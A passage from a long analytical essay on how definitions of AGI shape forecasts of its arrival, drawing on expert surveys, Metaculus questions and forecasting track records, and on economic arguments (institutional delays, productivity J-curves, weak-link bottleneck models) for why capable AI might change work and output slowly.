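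This is a good explanation for why companies have retreated from the term AGI, but a weaker one for why they have moved to superintelligence, which is just as vague. A company that mainly wanted clarity would have chosen a goal that outsiders could check. OpenAI has partly done so with its plan for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. But according to The Decoder, Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said they would "define what that means" when the time came.

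OpenAI's leaders may also have changed their minds about how AGI will arrive. In March 2025 the company wrote that it had once expected AI to jump suddenly from toy problems to world-changing ones, but now saw the first AGI as one step in a long series of increasingly useful systems. Altman had called AGI a surprisingly continuous thing in Davos more than a year earlier, so he did not invent this view to suit the 2025 negotiations. His expectations about timing have changed too. Fortune (2026) reports that he recalled discussing superintelligence with colleagues over lunch ten years ago, when none of them expected to live to see it.

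The Decoder points out that OpenAI rejected the idea that AGI would arrive at a single moment, then only months later signed a contract that depended on a single declaration of AGI. OpenAI had inherited that clause from 2019 and could not change it without Microsoft's agreement, which helps explain the apparent inconsistency. The later terms, under which payments do not depend on technical progress, fit the gradual view much better. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports a more recent proposal that also fits this view. Altman and Brockman want AI laboratories to agree on how far superintelligence may go, with safeguards in place before each step up.

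The blurring of the concept probably explains most of the general drift, since it affected companies with very different finances. Commercial interest better explains particular moments, such as the profit definition in 2023 and Brockman's announcement at a product launch. The belief in gradual progress seems sincere, but it cannot by itself explain why AGI went from the most important technological development in human history, as Brockman called it in 2019, to something whose arrival would have no significance. The standard must have fallen as well, because a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach would be hard to overlook. In December 2024, *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, by Heath, compared Altman's prediction that AGI would matter much less than people think with OpenAI's earlier promise that it could "elevate humanity". OpenAI now expects from superintelligence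 much of what it once expected from AGI, which makes it easier to say that AGI has come and changed little.

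## How much do forecasts of AGI depend on the definition?

Two people can expect the same progress in AI and still give dates for AGI that are many years apart, because they use different thresholds. A company that lowers its standard for AGI can bring its forecast forward without expecting faster progress.

### One path, many dates

Suppose five forecasters agree on every number in this invented example. At the start of 2027, AI can do 50% of office tasks as well as an expert, and this share rises by ten percentage points a year. AI can also do 10% of physical tasks, and that share rises by five points a year. Office tasks account for 40% of all paid work.

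| What the forecaster means by AGI | When AI gets there |
|---|---|
| Most office tasks | Early 2027 |
| Most paid work, including physical work | Mid-2030 |
| 90% of office tasks | Start of 2031 |
| All office tasks | Start of 2032 |
| All paid work, including physical work | Start of 2045 |

The second date depends on the share of all paid work that AI can do, which starts at 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10% = 26%. That share rises by 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7 percentage points a year, so it passes 50% after about 3.4 years. The five dates span 18 years, although the forecasters agree entirely about AI.

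A demanding definition also makes the date more sensitive to the pace of progress. If the share of office tasks AI can do rises by only five percentage points a year, AI still reaches "most" in 2027, but it reaches 90% in 2035 instead of 2031 and "all" in 2037 instead of 2032. If progress isn't linear and AI instead learns each year to do half of the office tasks it still can't do, it reaches 90% in 2029 and 99% in 2032 but never reaches 100%. When a definition requires every task, the date depends entirely on the hardest ones, even if hardly anybody needs them done.

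Real researchers' answers follow a similar pattern. *Forecasting Transformative AI: An Expert Survey* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 what share of paid human tasks AI could feasibly do, then and in the future. The median answer was 21.5% for 2018 and 60% for 2028. The median forecast gave AI an even chance of reaching 90% by 2043 and 99% by 2068. Respondents therefore expected the rise from 90% to 99% to take as long as the rise from 21.5% to 90%.

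### Every task or every job

Forecast dates for AGI sometimes differ by decades even when the definitions set nearly the same threshold. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, says in its *FAQ* that about 15% of those invited took part. That response rate is low, though most of the groups the researchers compared had responded at similar rates.

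Some respondents estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, defined as machines being able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions excluded work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and both included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

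Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Grace and her colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average curve gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116.

This is odd, because jobs consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better than people, it is hard to see which job they could not do. Yet the second date is 69 years later, and other surveys in the series also found a gap. The 2022 survey gave 2060 and 2164. The first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents and found a similar gap.

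Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they suggest several. Respondents asked about full automation had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just looked for the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In the 2024 preprint, they add that people may think of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or may have answered about adoption despite being told not to.

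The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues contains that last mistake. It describes full automation as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability, although the question expressly excludes deployment. Language models drafted most of the report, so the slip is only weak evidence about how human respondents read the question. Still, nobody should cite the 69 years as an expert forecast of slow adoption, because the question didn't ask about adoption, even if some respondents may have answered as though it did.

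Even when the definition stays the same, forecasts depend on how the question is asked. Half of the respondents gave the year in which HLMI would reach a certain probability, and their answers implied an even chance in 17 years. The other half gave the probability for certain years, and their answers implied an even chance in 34 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the published curve also depends on how analysts fit and average the answers. He favours combining the answers about tasks and jobs and showing how widely individuals differ. Showing the spread is a good idea, but a combined date is less helpful because it would fall somewhere between 2047 and 2116 and hide the best evidence that respondents had no settled view.

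The researchers also had trouble predicting the order of events. When they named jobs that would be among the last to be automated, their most common category was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, ahead of healthcare practitioners with 56. They gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050, which was 27 years away and three years after their date for machines that can do everything. In a later survey in the series, from December 2024, the median for such a problem was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came in September 2026 and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, while no machine is close to doing every human task. Forecasting a date for HLMI involves assuming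 some order in which abilities will arrive, and the researchers placed mathematics far too late in that order.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Users of the forecasting website Metaculus have been predicting when AGI will arrive since 2020, under two much more specific definitions. Anthony (2020) wrote the question about a "weakly general" system, and Barnett (2020) wrote a more demanding one about a "general AI system". Both require one unified system to pass every test. The criteria below come from Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), which reprints Anthony's question, and from a copy of Barnett's question on the prediction market Manifold.

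| | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | A Turing test of the type used for the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to; a good score in the maths section of the SAT, a US university entrance exam | At least 75% in every subject of a large question set, and 90% on average |
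| Practical skill | Explore all the rooms in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems; assemble a complicated model car from instructions |
| Median forecast, late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |

The two medians are more than five and a half years apart, probably in large part because of the model car, the only item in either list that needs a robot. Forecasters were also very unsure about the stronger question, putting half of the probability between October 2028 and June 2045. These figures predate Astra and the mathematical proofs of 2026.

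A change in these medians may not reflect a change in expectations about AI. Both had moved later by October 2025, while AI was improving quickly. The median was December 2026 in an older version of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* and April 2030 in an older version of the stronger question. One reason may be that forecasters had read the resolution criteria more closely. On Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a user who bet against it cited *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system.

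Some of the criteria are outdated. The weaker question requires that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams, which was a sensible precaution in 2020. Developers now train models on much of the public internet, so a model could answer every SAT question correctly and still not qualify. Companies also have little commercial reason to work on an Atari game from 1984. The question could therefore stay open for years after most people would say that weak AGI, as its author meant it, had arrived.

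The tests may be too easy in other ways. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the concern that a rigid system, unable to develop new abilities for itself, could still pass. Traders put the chance that whichever system settled the question would not deserve the name AGI at 76%, though there were only seven of them. Neither Metaculus question tests whether the system can hold down a job.

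People may also disagree about whether a system has passed. For the weaker question, the author and two AI experts he chooses then decide by majority vote. This guarantees an answer, but forecasters also have to guess how three people will vote. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander complains that prediction markets and Metaculus are "constantly trying to screw you over by gaming resolution criteria". He exaggerates, but a forecast about an exact set of rules can reflect those rules much more than it reflects AI.

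### How wrong have forecasters been?

Forecasts of AGI are harder to score than forecasts of narrower things, because people disagree about whether AGI has arrived. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who has taken part in a forecasting panel since August 2025, checked 18 months of predictions, including his own. He found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting geopolitical events, were among the least accurate, and AI experts did better. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

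| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
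| Large effects on GDP and employment | None yet (most forecasters) | None by October 2026 |

Test scores and revenue are difficult to compare directly, but we can compare how early each result came. Todd expected models to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030, and they came close to that more than three years early. Revenue passed the superforecasters' figure only about five months early.

The comparison is not entirely fair, because different people made the two forecasts, but Todd's own predictions show a similar difference. His forecasts for both benchmarks were far too low, yet his forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress published in 2025, is an exception. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario overall, but that its revenue forecast was too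 low. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

Todd gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether this would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score that went from 2% to 4% will later go from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, though it is natural to expect a rise only to 12%.

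So forecasters have underestimated AI's capabilities more than its social effects, at least over this short period. They greatly underestimated what AI could do, somewhat underestimated how much people would use it and pay for it, and were about right that the wider economy would not yet look different. In early 2025 Todd wrote that "most of the economy will probably continue pretty much as normal for a while", which is close to what Altman and Karpathy expect.

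The last of these successes deserves less credit than it seems to. "No large effect yet" is a safe prediction for almost any technology over 18 months, and a forecaster who knew nothing about AI could have made it. Underestimating AI may also have kept these forecasters from overestimating how quickly it would affect the economy. If they had known in 2025 how good AI would be by late 2026, many would presumably have predicted larger effects on work, and they would have been wrong.

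Some well-known failures support this. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September. The only success was about pure capability, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Three of the four failures were about work: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. However, five predictions are a very small sample, and the site picks the most prominent ones, which are likely to be the most extreme.

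### Forecasting events instead

Several groups now avoid the trouble with the word "AGI" by forecasting events that can be described without it. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project Todd joined, surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month. Its questions cover topics such as the share of working hours in which people use AI, the electricity AI consumes and the solution of a Millennium Prize problem. Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting capability, deployment and social transformation separately. They also suggest events that should make planners revise their assumptions, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

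Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast when there will be a "superhuman AI researcher". Roughly, this means AI so capable that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In November 2026, they all thought AI would probably reach this point in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. A reader who thinks AGI must be able to do physical work such as fixing a sink can still understand the forecast and disagree with it.

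Forecasting a named event is a clear improvement. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a round-up written in a month when many people revised their timelines, has a section headed "Time Until What?", and naming an event at least answers that question. It also lets people choose the event they care about. One reader of AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 survey objected that AI could kill everyone before anybody observed HLMI or full automation, and that the dates for those events were therefore of little use in predicting the danger.

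Specific events can also mislead forecasters, because they can happen without the broader ability they were supposed to indicate. In 2023, a machine that could solve a Millennium Prize problem would have sounded able to do nearly anything. AI has now solved one and still does ordinary office work badly. Forecasters who had replaced "AGI" with "solves a Millennium Prize problem" would have had a precise question whose answer was misleading. A longer list of events helps, but it will leave out whatever nobody thought of, and it doesn't give a government a single date to plan around. Some events are also harder to observe than they seem. For example, whether an AI counts as a superhuman AI researcher depends on what a company would prefer if it had to choose, but no company actually has to make that choice.

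Definitions explain only part of the disagreement about when advanced AI will come, so better questions will not produce agreement by themselves. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, who work in the same organisation and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about the timing.

The most useful forecasts for assessing the claim that AGI will change little at first would be conditional. For example, if AI can do 90% of office tasks at expert level by the end of 2028, what will unemployment be at the end of 2030? Someone who expects that level in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2040 can both answer, and comparing their answers would show whether they also disagree about its effects. But nobody can score the answers unless the condition comes true. Alexander reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary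 questions, but whether they can do the same on conditional ones is still an open problem.

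## Why might a capable system change society slowly?

Someone could correctly forecast what AI will be able to do and still not know how soon it will change people's lives. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that these changes would come long after the capabilities. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades.

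### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages that people often treat as one. Researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms begin to use the products, and organisations, laws and habits then adapt. The examples in this table come from Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
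|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Computing power, cost, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Making the product reliable enough, which requires feedback from real use |
| Early use | Individuals making simple apps with AI | The time people need to change their routines and learn what can go wrong |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation of software | Changes to workplaces, training, laws and norms |

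A company can release a new model to the whole world in one day, but that doesn't mean people will use it. Development and use also depend on each other, because developers learn from users what to fix. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed harder tests, which produced better data, but this took more than two decades because a car that makes mistakes can kill people.

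Narayanan and Kapoor say this argument holds however fast research on AI methods becomes. This is their boldest claim, and it depends on people continuing to do most of the work in the later stages. If AI systems could build the products and reorganise the firms, faster research would speed up those stages too.

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published a month later, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no level of capability will bring sudden effects. The atomic bomb was a clear milestone because nobody could miss the explosion and it changed world politics almost at once. They expect AGI to be hard to recognise and to have no immediate impact, so they think a company's announcement that it has built AGI should not change anyone's plans. They also argue that OpenAI's definition describes the state of the world rather than a property of a system. For example, an AI cannot outperform a medical researcher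 unless society allows it to run large experiments on people.

This last argument goes too far. A surgeon who moves abroad still knows how to operate while waiting for a local licence, and Nilsson's employment test similarly separates what a machine could do from what people let it do. But Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a laboratory test will often be unconvincing. For many jobs, nobody will know whether a system can do the work until an employer tries using it.

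One of their predictions already looks doubtful. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the 2025 essay, quotes their forecast that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at predicting geopolitical events. According to Scott Alexander, AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. This is evidence against their view that people are already close to the limit of what is possible in many fields. The case for slow adoption does not depend on that view, because a hospital can be slow to adopt even a very capable system.

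### Errors, blame and missing knowledge

Reliability is the most common obstacle between a capable model and a useful product. Suppose a job has 20 steps and an AI agent gets each step right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the agent completes the job without a mistake 82% of the time. At 95% per step, that falls to 36%.

The pattern of errors matters as well as their number. If a system gets 90% of invoices right and fails only on those in foreign currencies, a firm can send the foreign ones to a person and stop checking the rest. If the errors are random, the firm has to keep checking every invoice. Kapoor, Narayanan and other researchers have therefore proposed, in the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy.

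Tests before release may not reveal how a product will behave in use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool that the hospital software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate when Epic validated it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

Unclear responsibility for an AI tool's mistakes can slow its adoption. Fortune's *AI adoption at scale is hard. Look at India* (2025) argues that adoption stalls when institutions leave individuals or isolated teams to judge the outputs, manage the errors and carry the liability. An employee then has good reason to avoid the tool, even if it would help the firm on average, because she would get little credit for the hours it saves and all the blame for a disaster. The firm can fix this by deciding who is responsible, but that depends more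 on internal discussion and legal work than on better models. The OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence* adds more ordinary obstacles. Managers are unsure whether AI will pay for itself and what regulators will require, and their firms lack skilled staff and well-organised data.

A lot of what a system would need to know is also not in any dataset. Employees know which customer always pays late and which rule everyone ignores, but nobody has written this down. Privacy laws keep other information, such as medical records, away from AI companies. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looks like one. An AI researcher told her this was a textbook problem that a model could easily learn. Patel replies that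 the answer depends on how her laboratory prepares its slides, and that building a separate training programme for every small task like this would cost more than it saved.

People can gain some new knowledge only by experiment. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight years to test. If AI cuts discovery to a day, patients wait eight years instead of twelve. AI might also find ten times as many promising drugs, but hospitals would need far more patients and staff to test them all at once.

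Some of these delays could be shortened. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticise people who ignore clinical trials when they predict that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases, as well as people who cite the trials as the end of the discussion. They would go on to ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. Kapoor and his colleagues place themselves among the few who take both AI's potential and the obstacles to it seriously.

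In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argued against expecting a sudden transformation. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues expected AI's capabilities to continue improving quickly and wanted "dramatic institutional change" to keep up. They still think that people and organisations will determine how fast society changes. But if institutions can reform, a forecast of slow change is partly a forecast about politics. Kapoor and colleagues mention the resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. A single vote could end that kind of delay, or it could last for decades.

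### The electric factory

The best-known precedent for a long delay is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's summary of his findings, electric dynamos were "everywhere but in the productivity statistics" for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station.

Factories were slow to benefit from electricity partly because owners had to reorganize them to use it well. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, and the machines stood in lines along it. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor left the shaft and layout unchanged, so the factory was hardly more efficient. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order the work moved through the building, which led to the production line. Workers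 had more autonomy in these factories, so firms also had to hire and train them differently. No one knew the best arrangement in advance, and each industry had to find its own by trial and error.

AI could follow the same course. If a clerk drafts a letter in one minute instead of thirty, but three managers still take a week to approve it, the customer waits about as long as before. The letter will arrive noticeably sooner only when the firm changes the approval process.

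AI differs from electricity in two ways that suggest a delay shorter than 40 years. Firms had to rearrange their factories to use electricity, whereas AI goes straight to individuals, with perhaps 800 million to a billion people using language models every week, according to a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026). Changing an office procedure is also cheaper than rebuilding a factory. These differences don't remove the delay, because people can use chatbots while their employers go on working as before.

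Reorganisation also distorts productivity statistics, in a pattern that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve. For example, a firm with 100 employees might produce $10 million of output a year. If it assigns ten of them to redesign its procedures and train their colleagues, its output falls to $9 million. The new procedures are valuable, as a new machine would be, but official statistics don't count them as output. Measured productivity therefore falls by 10%, although everyone is working as hard as before.

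Two years later the redesign is complete, and the 100 employees produce $12 million. Productivity seems to have jumped by a third from $9 million, although the firm is only 20% better off than at the start. Part of the jump is a return on the work that nobody counted. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

Flat productivity figures soon after AGI would be hard to interpret, because the system might not be very useful, or firms might be spending heavily on preparing to use it. The second explanation, known as the productivity J-curve, would be unconvincing if the firms that reorganised first had also gained nothing after several years.

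### Bottleneck tasks

Even a firm that adopts AI fully may gain less than its managers expect because of bottleneck tasks, which AI cannot yet do and which limit the output of everything that depends on them. Suppose a firm needs 100 hours of work to make one unit of its product, and AI can speed up tasks that take 80 of those hours. People still have to do the other 20 hours of work at the old speed.

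| What AI speeds up | Hours needed per unit | Output compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1 |
| 80 hours of tasks, tenfold | 8 + 20 = 28 | 3.6 times |
| 80 hours of tasks, a hundredfold | 0.8 + 20 = 20.8 | 4.8 times |
| 80 hours of tasks, to no time at all | 0 + 20 = 20 | 5 times |
| 90 hours of tasks, tenfold | 9 + 10 = 19 | 5.3 times |

Suppose a project takes 100 hours of work and AI can help with 80 of them. Even if the AI did those 80 hours of work instantly, the other 20 would remain, so output could rise at most fivefold. Speeding up 90 of the hours tenfold would raise output slightly more, because the project would then take 19 hours. An AI that is excellent at most tasks but useless at the rest can therefore have less effect than one that is fairly good at nearly all of them.

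These figures assume that employees can move to the remaining tasks and that customers want the extra output. They also describe only firms that use the AI. If a tenth of equally large firms adopt the tenfold version and the others change nothing, total output rises by about 26% (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3.6 = 1.26), even though each adopting firm produces more than three times as much as before. If that happened over ten years, it would add a little over two percentage points to annual growth, which is a lot by historical standards.

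Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, call bottleneck tasks "weak links" and have built a model of the whole economy around them. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones observes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. People still have to decide which calculations are worth doing.

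Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, work out what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same:

$$\frac{\text{new output}}{\text{old output}}=\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Here s is the share of GDP that currently pays for those tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is close to 0, extra output from one task is nearly worthless without more of the others, like extra car bodies without engines. If σ is 1 or above, infinite productivity at even one task would make total output infinite, which is unrealistic.

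If σ is one half, the exponent is 1, and automating 80% of the economy gives the same fivefold ceiling as in the table. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3, at which output would only double. They also consider AI that takes over all the work a person could do remotely at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. Output would then rise by less than a fifth with a σ of 0.3, by 50% with one half, and would more than triple with three quarters. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, which economists can estimate only roughly.

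The formula also holds fixed the number of people doing the remaining tasks. If the displaced office workers all became electricians and nurses, and did those jobs as well as the people already in them, the gain in the same model would be nearly 50%, even with a σ of 0.3. Retraining them would take years, so the smaller figure is a better estimate of the short-run gain.

Jones and Tonetti studied US business since 1950 to see whether weak links had mattered in the past. They estimate that if firms had kept using machines for the same set of tasks as in 1950, however good those machines became, 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened. With a σ of 0.1, the figure is 57%. On either estimate, most of the growth came from giving machines new tasks. The evidence is weaker than these percentages suggest, because Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to find out which tasks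 firms automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic".

They then simulate the future, assuming that automation speeds up the discovery of new ideas as well as the production of goods. If machines go on improving relative to people at the rate typical of US business, growth rises only from about 2% to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above their old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and becomes explosive around 2060. The explosion happens only when machines take over the last weak links. If machines can never do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls back towards the rate at which people get better at those tasks.

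Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about growth to these bottlenecks. But not every optimist rejects the model. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) agrees with much of a talk by Jones but forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, mainly because it expects automation sooner.

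In the simulation based on ordinary US business, the path that ends in an explosion and the path that ends in stagnation are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so a slow start is poor evidence that change will stay slow. *AI is Not Normal Technology* criticises Narayanan and Kapoor for concluding from gradual effects that AI resembles earlier technologies, when the effects might be gradual only at first.

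In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms switch to a machine as soon as it becomes cheaper than a worker, yet growth is still slow. Weak links and slow institutions are therefore separate reasons to expect little change. How much the weak links matter also depends on whether AGI has to do physical work. If it does every job, using robots where necessary, the only remaining bottlenecks are the tasks people insist on keeping for themselves.

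### When AI replaces the worker

Electricity and computers were tools that people had to learn to use. An artist may need years to master a new drawing program, but the artist's client can switch to an image generator in an afternoon. If AGI can replace a worker, firms may need to adapt much less than they did to earlier tools.

Patel calls it "cope" to blame slow diffusion for AI's limited economic effect, because he thinks the models of late 2025 lacked the necessary abilities. He again compares AGI to a capable immigrant, quoting Steven Byrnes, who writes about AGI safety and points out that such people join an economy straight away. Patel thinks AGI would be even easier to take on than a person. It could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes and learn from the other AI employees. Hiring is risky because an employer can't be sure how good a candidate is, but every new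 copy of a proven AI worker would be as good as the last.

This reply is strong for jobs that a person could do remotely and where mistakes do little harm or are easy to spot. An employer who already sends translations to a freelancer abroad could send them to an AI without reorganising anything. Patel himself says the reply also requires an AI that learns on the job. As the macrophage example shows, no one can train a system in advance for every laboratory's habits. GPT-6 Astra does not learn on the job, so its poor results in offices are not evidence of how quickly firms would take on the kind of worker Patel describes.

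The comparison between AI workers and immigrants also gives reasons to expect slow change. A skilled doctor who moves to another country may wait years for permission to practise. The law may require a licensed person to sign a building plan or prescribe a drug, and a court can punish that person for negligence. An AI worker would face the same rules, and it could not take legal responsibility. In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor are "extremely skeptical" that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" that need no careful testing or integration.

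When factories replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, they gained little because the rest of the factory stayed the same. A drop-in AI worker differs because it saves the employer a salary immediately. Firms could therefore replace people quickly, greatly affecting those who lost their jobs, while the economy's output grew slowly because the bottlenecks remained.

In the discussion below his essay *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI*, Byrnes argues that many economists go wrong because they are used to thinking of machines as equipment. He compares AGI to a growing population, which produces more and also wants more, so the whole economy expands. This is a fair criticism of anyone who relies only on the history of electricity, but less fair to Jones and Tonetti. In their model, machines can take over any task completely, and growth becomes explosive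 if they take over all of them. Jones and Tonetti disagree with Byrnes mostly about how long it will take to automate the last tasks.

### New firms and AI that installs itself

AI can spread even if old firms do not adapt, provided new ones can replace them. *Lab vs. Life* suggests that nimble start-ups, countries with little regulation, or companies that ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws, could adopt AI early and outcompete their rivals. In the earlier example, the tenth of firms that adopt the tenfold version already make 28% of all output, because each produces 3.6 times as much as before. If they can lower their prices and keep growing, their rivals have to copy them or close, and the technology spreads much faster than if those rivals had to be persuaded to adopt it.

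This is most plausible in businesses such as software, translation and design, where a new firm needs little equipment and customers can easily change supplier. It is much less plausible for hospitals, banks and power companies. A start-up can't open a hospital without a building and a licence, and patients may not trust it for years. Altman found that even in software, people kept buying from the same companies. Uber's example shows that breaking the rules works best when customers like the result and no one dies because of it.

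AI may also be able to do the work of adopting it. Companies usually need engineers to connect a new system to their old ones, clean up their data and write instructions for the staff. A capable AI could do most of this, and could adapt to the way a company already works. This is the most direct challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that better methods do not speed up the later stages.

But bottlenecks also limit how much AI can speed up adoption. Suppose a firm needs eight months of technical work to introduce a system, then four months to negotiate with staff, get a regulator's approval and decide who is responsible for mistakes. If AI does the technical work ten times faster, the project takes 4.8 months instead of twelve. Similar gains across an economy could shorten adoption from decades to years, but not to weeks unless people also let AI make the decisions that take up the other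 four months. *Lab vs. Life* concludes that Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast depends partly on such a choice, since they expect people to keep supervising AI even when it would be quicker not to.

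## What has AI changed so far in work and the economy?

By late 2026, AI had spread widely, but most firms still used it lightly. Its measured effects were close to zero on average but much larger for a few groups, especially young people seeking a first office job and freelancers doing small tasks. Economists still disagree about how much of this is due to AI.

### How many people and firms use it?

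The Australian Treasury's figure of 800 million to a billion weekly users includes people who use chatbots only for personal tasks, so it is a poor measure of AI use at work. Surveys of firms measure how heavily they use AI. Il Sole 24 Ore, drawing on a European Central Bank (ECB) survey of more than 5,000 businesses, reported that 70% of euro-area firms used AI in the last four months of 2025, but only 7% used it intensively. Almost half of the firms that did not yet use AI planned to invest in it in 2026.

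Employers strongly affect how much workers use chatbots. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports a late-2024 survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations where chatbots can clearly save time, such as accounting, software development and teaching. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged chatbots, bought a business version and trained their staff, 93% had used one but only 28% did so daily, and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day.

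### Revenue, investment and productivity

By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together were bringing in $100 billion a year in revenue by July 2026. That is remarkable for two young companies, but only about a thousandth of the world's annual output. Revenue is also a rough measure of usefulness, since it leaves out the time people save with free chatbots and includes subscriptions that nobody uses.

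Spending on data centres can raise national output before anyone benefits from the AI inside them. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $10 billion, including $6 billion of imported chips. Statisticians count the full $10 billion as investment and subtract the imports, so GDP rises by $4 billion that year even if the data centre sits unused. Using AI can raise output separately, for example when an accounting firm serves more clients with the same staff. Only growth of this second kind is evidence that AI is useful.

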